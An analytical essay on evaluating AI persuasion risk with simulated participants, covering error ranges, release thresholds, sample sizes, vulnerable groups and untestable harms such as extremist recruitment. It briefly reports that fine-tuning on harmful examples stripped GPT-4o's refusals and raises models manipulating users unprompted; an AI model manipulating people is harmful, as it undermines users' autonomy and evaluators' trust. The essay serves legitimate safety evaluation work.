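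The test does show developers whether a model is willing to persuade, which scores that count refusals as failures do not. If a model refuses but could persuade, removing its safeguards would make it dangerous. Kowal and colleagues showed that refusals can be fragile by training GPT-4o on harmful examples, after which it almost never refused. However, the main version of the test prompts models to persuade, so it measures compliance and would miss a model that manipulated users unprompted.

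### A limit of 10 points

To assess a model's effects, an assessor has to compare a measured effect with a limit. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that shifts people's beliefs by more than 10 points, then find that its simulated participants' beliefs shift by 7.

| Error in the simulation | Human shift when it shows 7 | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shows half the human shift | 14 | Above |
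| None | 7 | Below |
| Shows double the human shift | 3.5 | Far below |

The same reading can mean that the model is well over the limit or only a third of the way to it. In the environmental experiment by Doudkin and colleagues, the most realistic synthetic participants overstated change by a factor of up to 16, while uncorrected simulations of headline experiments produced only 39% of the human effect. If errors could fall anywhere in that range, a reading of 7 points could correspond to a human shift of 0.4 to 18 points. Those figures come from different simulators and tasks, so a company could expect a narrower range for a simulator it had checked on similar conversations.

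Suppose such checks show that the human shift is always between half and twice the simulated one. Then the company can work out which readings settle the question:

reading that shows the model is below the limit = 10 / 2 = 5 or less

reading that shows it is above the limit = 10 / 0.5 = 20 or more

Any value in between, including 7, requires a human study. The calculation assumes that the new model's errors fall within the same range as those of earlier models.

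A large developer could afford a study big enough to settle the matter. If belief shifts have a standard deviation of 22 points, as in PUPPET, and the true effect is 7 points, the developer would need about 840 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is below 10 points. The difficulty is repeating the study for every model version, subject and country.

### False reassurance and false alarm

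A simulation that reads too low can lead a company to release a dangerous model. One that reads too high can delay a useful model or add safeguards that make it refuse reasonable requests, such as helping someone argue for a policy. How cautious a company should be depends on how bad each mistake is. If p is the probability that the model exceeds the limit, release has the lower expected cost when

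p < cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of false reassurance)

If releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the company should release only if the probability that the model is dangerous is below 1/21, or about 5%. A simulated reading of 7 that could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction would rarely justify that much confidence.

The company can also test the model on people before deciding. Since a human study usually costs much less than either mistake, a false alarm from the simulation may only mean paying for a study that finds nothing wrong. But if the company treats a falsely reassuring result as final, it won't run the human study that could reveal the error.

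Repeated false alarms are still a problem. If simulations of this kind often overstate persuasion, as many of the earlier comparisons suggest, staff may begin to ignore the warnings. Scores can also be too high to help a company decide which models to examine more closely, as with the success rates of more than 80% in the Shanghai experiment.

### Vulnerable people and small samples

A limit on the average shift can also miss serious harm to a minority. Suppose 95% of people move 5 points and 5% move 60. The average is 7.75 points, below the limit of 10, but if a million people used the model, 50,000 would move 60 points. A simulation with the right average could miss this group completely, because simulated answers usually vary less than people's.

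Human studies can also miss dangerous reactions in a small group. A sample of 600 would include only about 30 people from a group that makes up 5% of the population, and the researchers might not know what those people have in common. Rarer reactions may not appear at all. If none of the 600 participants reacts dangerously, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/600, or 0.5%, with 95% confidence, which would be 5,000 people among a million users.

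People who volunteer for online studies may also differ from those most at risk, such as someone in a mental health crisis. Akbulut and colleagues did not study techniques tailored to vulnerable groups, and they name mental health, companionship and romance as settings that need further work. They did count how many people crossed a threshold instead of averaging everyone's shift, which makes a large change in a minority easier to see. An assessor could also set a limit on the share of people who shift by more than, say, 40 points.

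A simulation might help find groups worth studying. A company could run the same conversation with personas of lonely people, teenagers or people in debt, then recruit real people from the groups whose personas seem most affected, where that is ethical. But a simulation that finds no difference between groups would be poor evidence that none exists, because simulations predict such differences less well than they predict average effects.

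### Harms that researchers cannot test on people

For the most serious harms, such as recruitment to terrorism, researchers cannot ethically run an experiment to measure the effect on people. Simulation is most tempting for these harms, but its errors are also hardest to detect, and it could overestimate or underestimate the risk. A simulated persuadee with a chat model's tendency to agree might accept extremist arguments too readily. One whose safety training makes it reject such material might resist arguments that would influence some people. Underestimating the risk in this way would be especially dangerous, because the developer would take resistance caused by safety training as evidence that people would resist too.

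Testing people on a milder topic only partly solves the problem. The Google DeepMind researchers found that results on one topic did not predict results on the others, even though all three were fairly ordinary. Someone who switches investment funds after a conversation may respond quite differently to an extremist. King writes that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test higher-stakes situations ethically, including discussions of deeply held personal beliefs. Such studies would be closer to the most dangerous situations, but researchers still couldn't measure how well an AI recruits terrorists.

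For subjects where the aim of persuasion is always harmful, assessors can rely more on a test of whether a model attempts persuasion than on a simulated success rate. If the model reliably refuses, its unknown ability to persuade matters less, and refusing blocks no acceptable use. On subjects like elections or health, refusing every attempt at persuasion would also block legitimate campaigns, so both the size of the effect and how the model achieves it matter.

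### What each use requires

The least demanding use of simulated participants is choosing what to test on people. A developer might simulate conversations on thirty topics and run human studies on the five with the largest simulated effects. As with screening messages, the simulation only has to choose better than chance. The developer should also test a few of the topics that ranked low.

A simulation must meet a higher standard if it is used to screen every version of a model during development, because a version that passes may get no human test. It has to catch nearly all the dangerous versions, even if it also raises many false alarms. To be 95% confident that the simulation misses fewer than one dangerous version in ten, a developer would need it to catch 29 out of 29 versions that human studies had already shown to be dangerous. Few developers are likely to have that many, though they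 could deliberately train some models to be unusually persuasive and use those as test cases.

To compare two versions of a model, a simulation must predict which one has the larger effect on people. A correct prediction for one pair is weak evidence, since guessing would be right half the time. Correct predictions for six separate pairs would be stronger evidence, because guessing would get all six right only once in 64 attempts. But each pair needs a human study precise enough to show which version was more persuasive, and Google's comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro was not that precise. A simulation can produce thousands of conversations and a tiny margin of error, but that margin applies only to the simulated participants.

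Releasing a model requires the strongest evidence. A high simulated score can justify a delay or a human study without proof that the simulation is accurate, and under Google's framework it could count towards an alert. A low score can justify release only if human studies of similar models, subjects and users have shown how far the simulation might understate the effect, and the score stays below the limit after allowing for an error of that size. If human data from the new model are also available, the assessor can use them to correct the simulated result. xAI's 8% win rate came with no human data of either kind, so it supports only the conclusion that Grok 4.20 is poor at getting Grok 3 Mini to say a codeword, which is narrower than the conclusion xAI drew.
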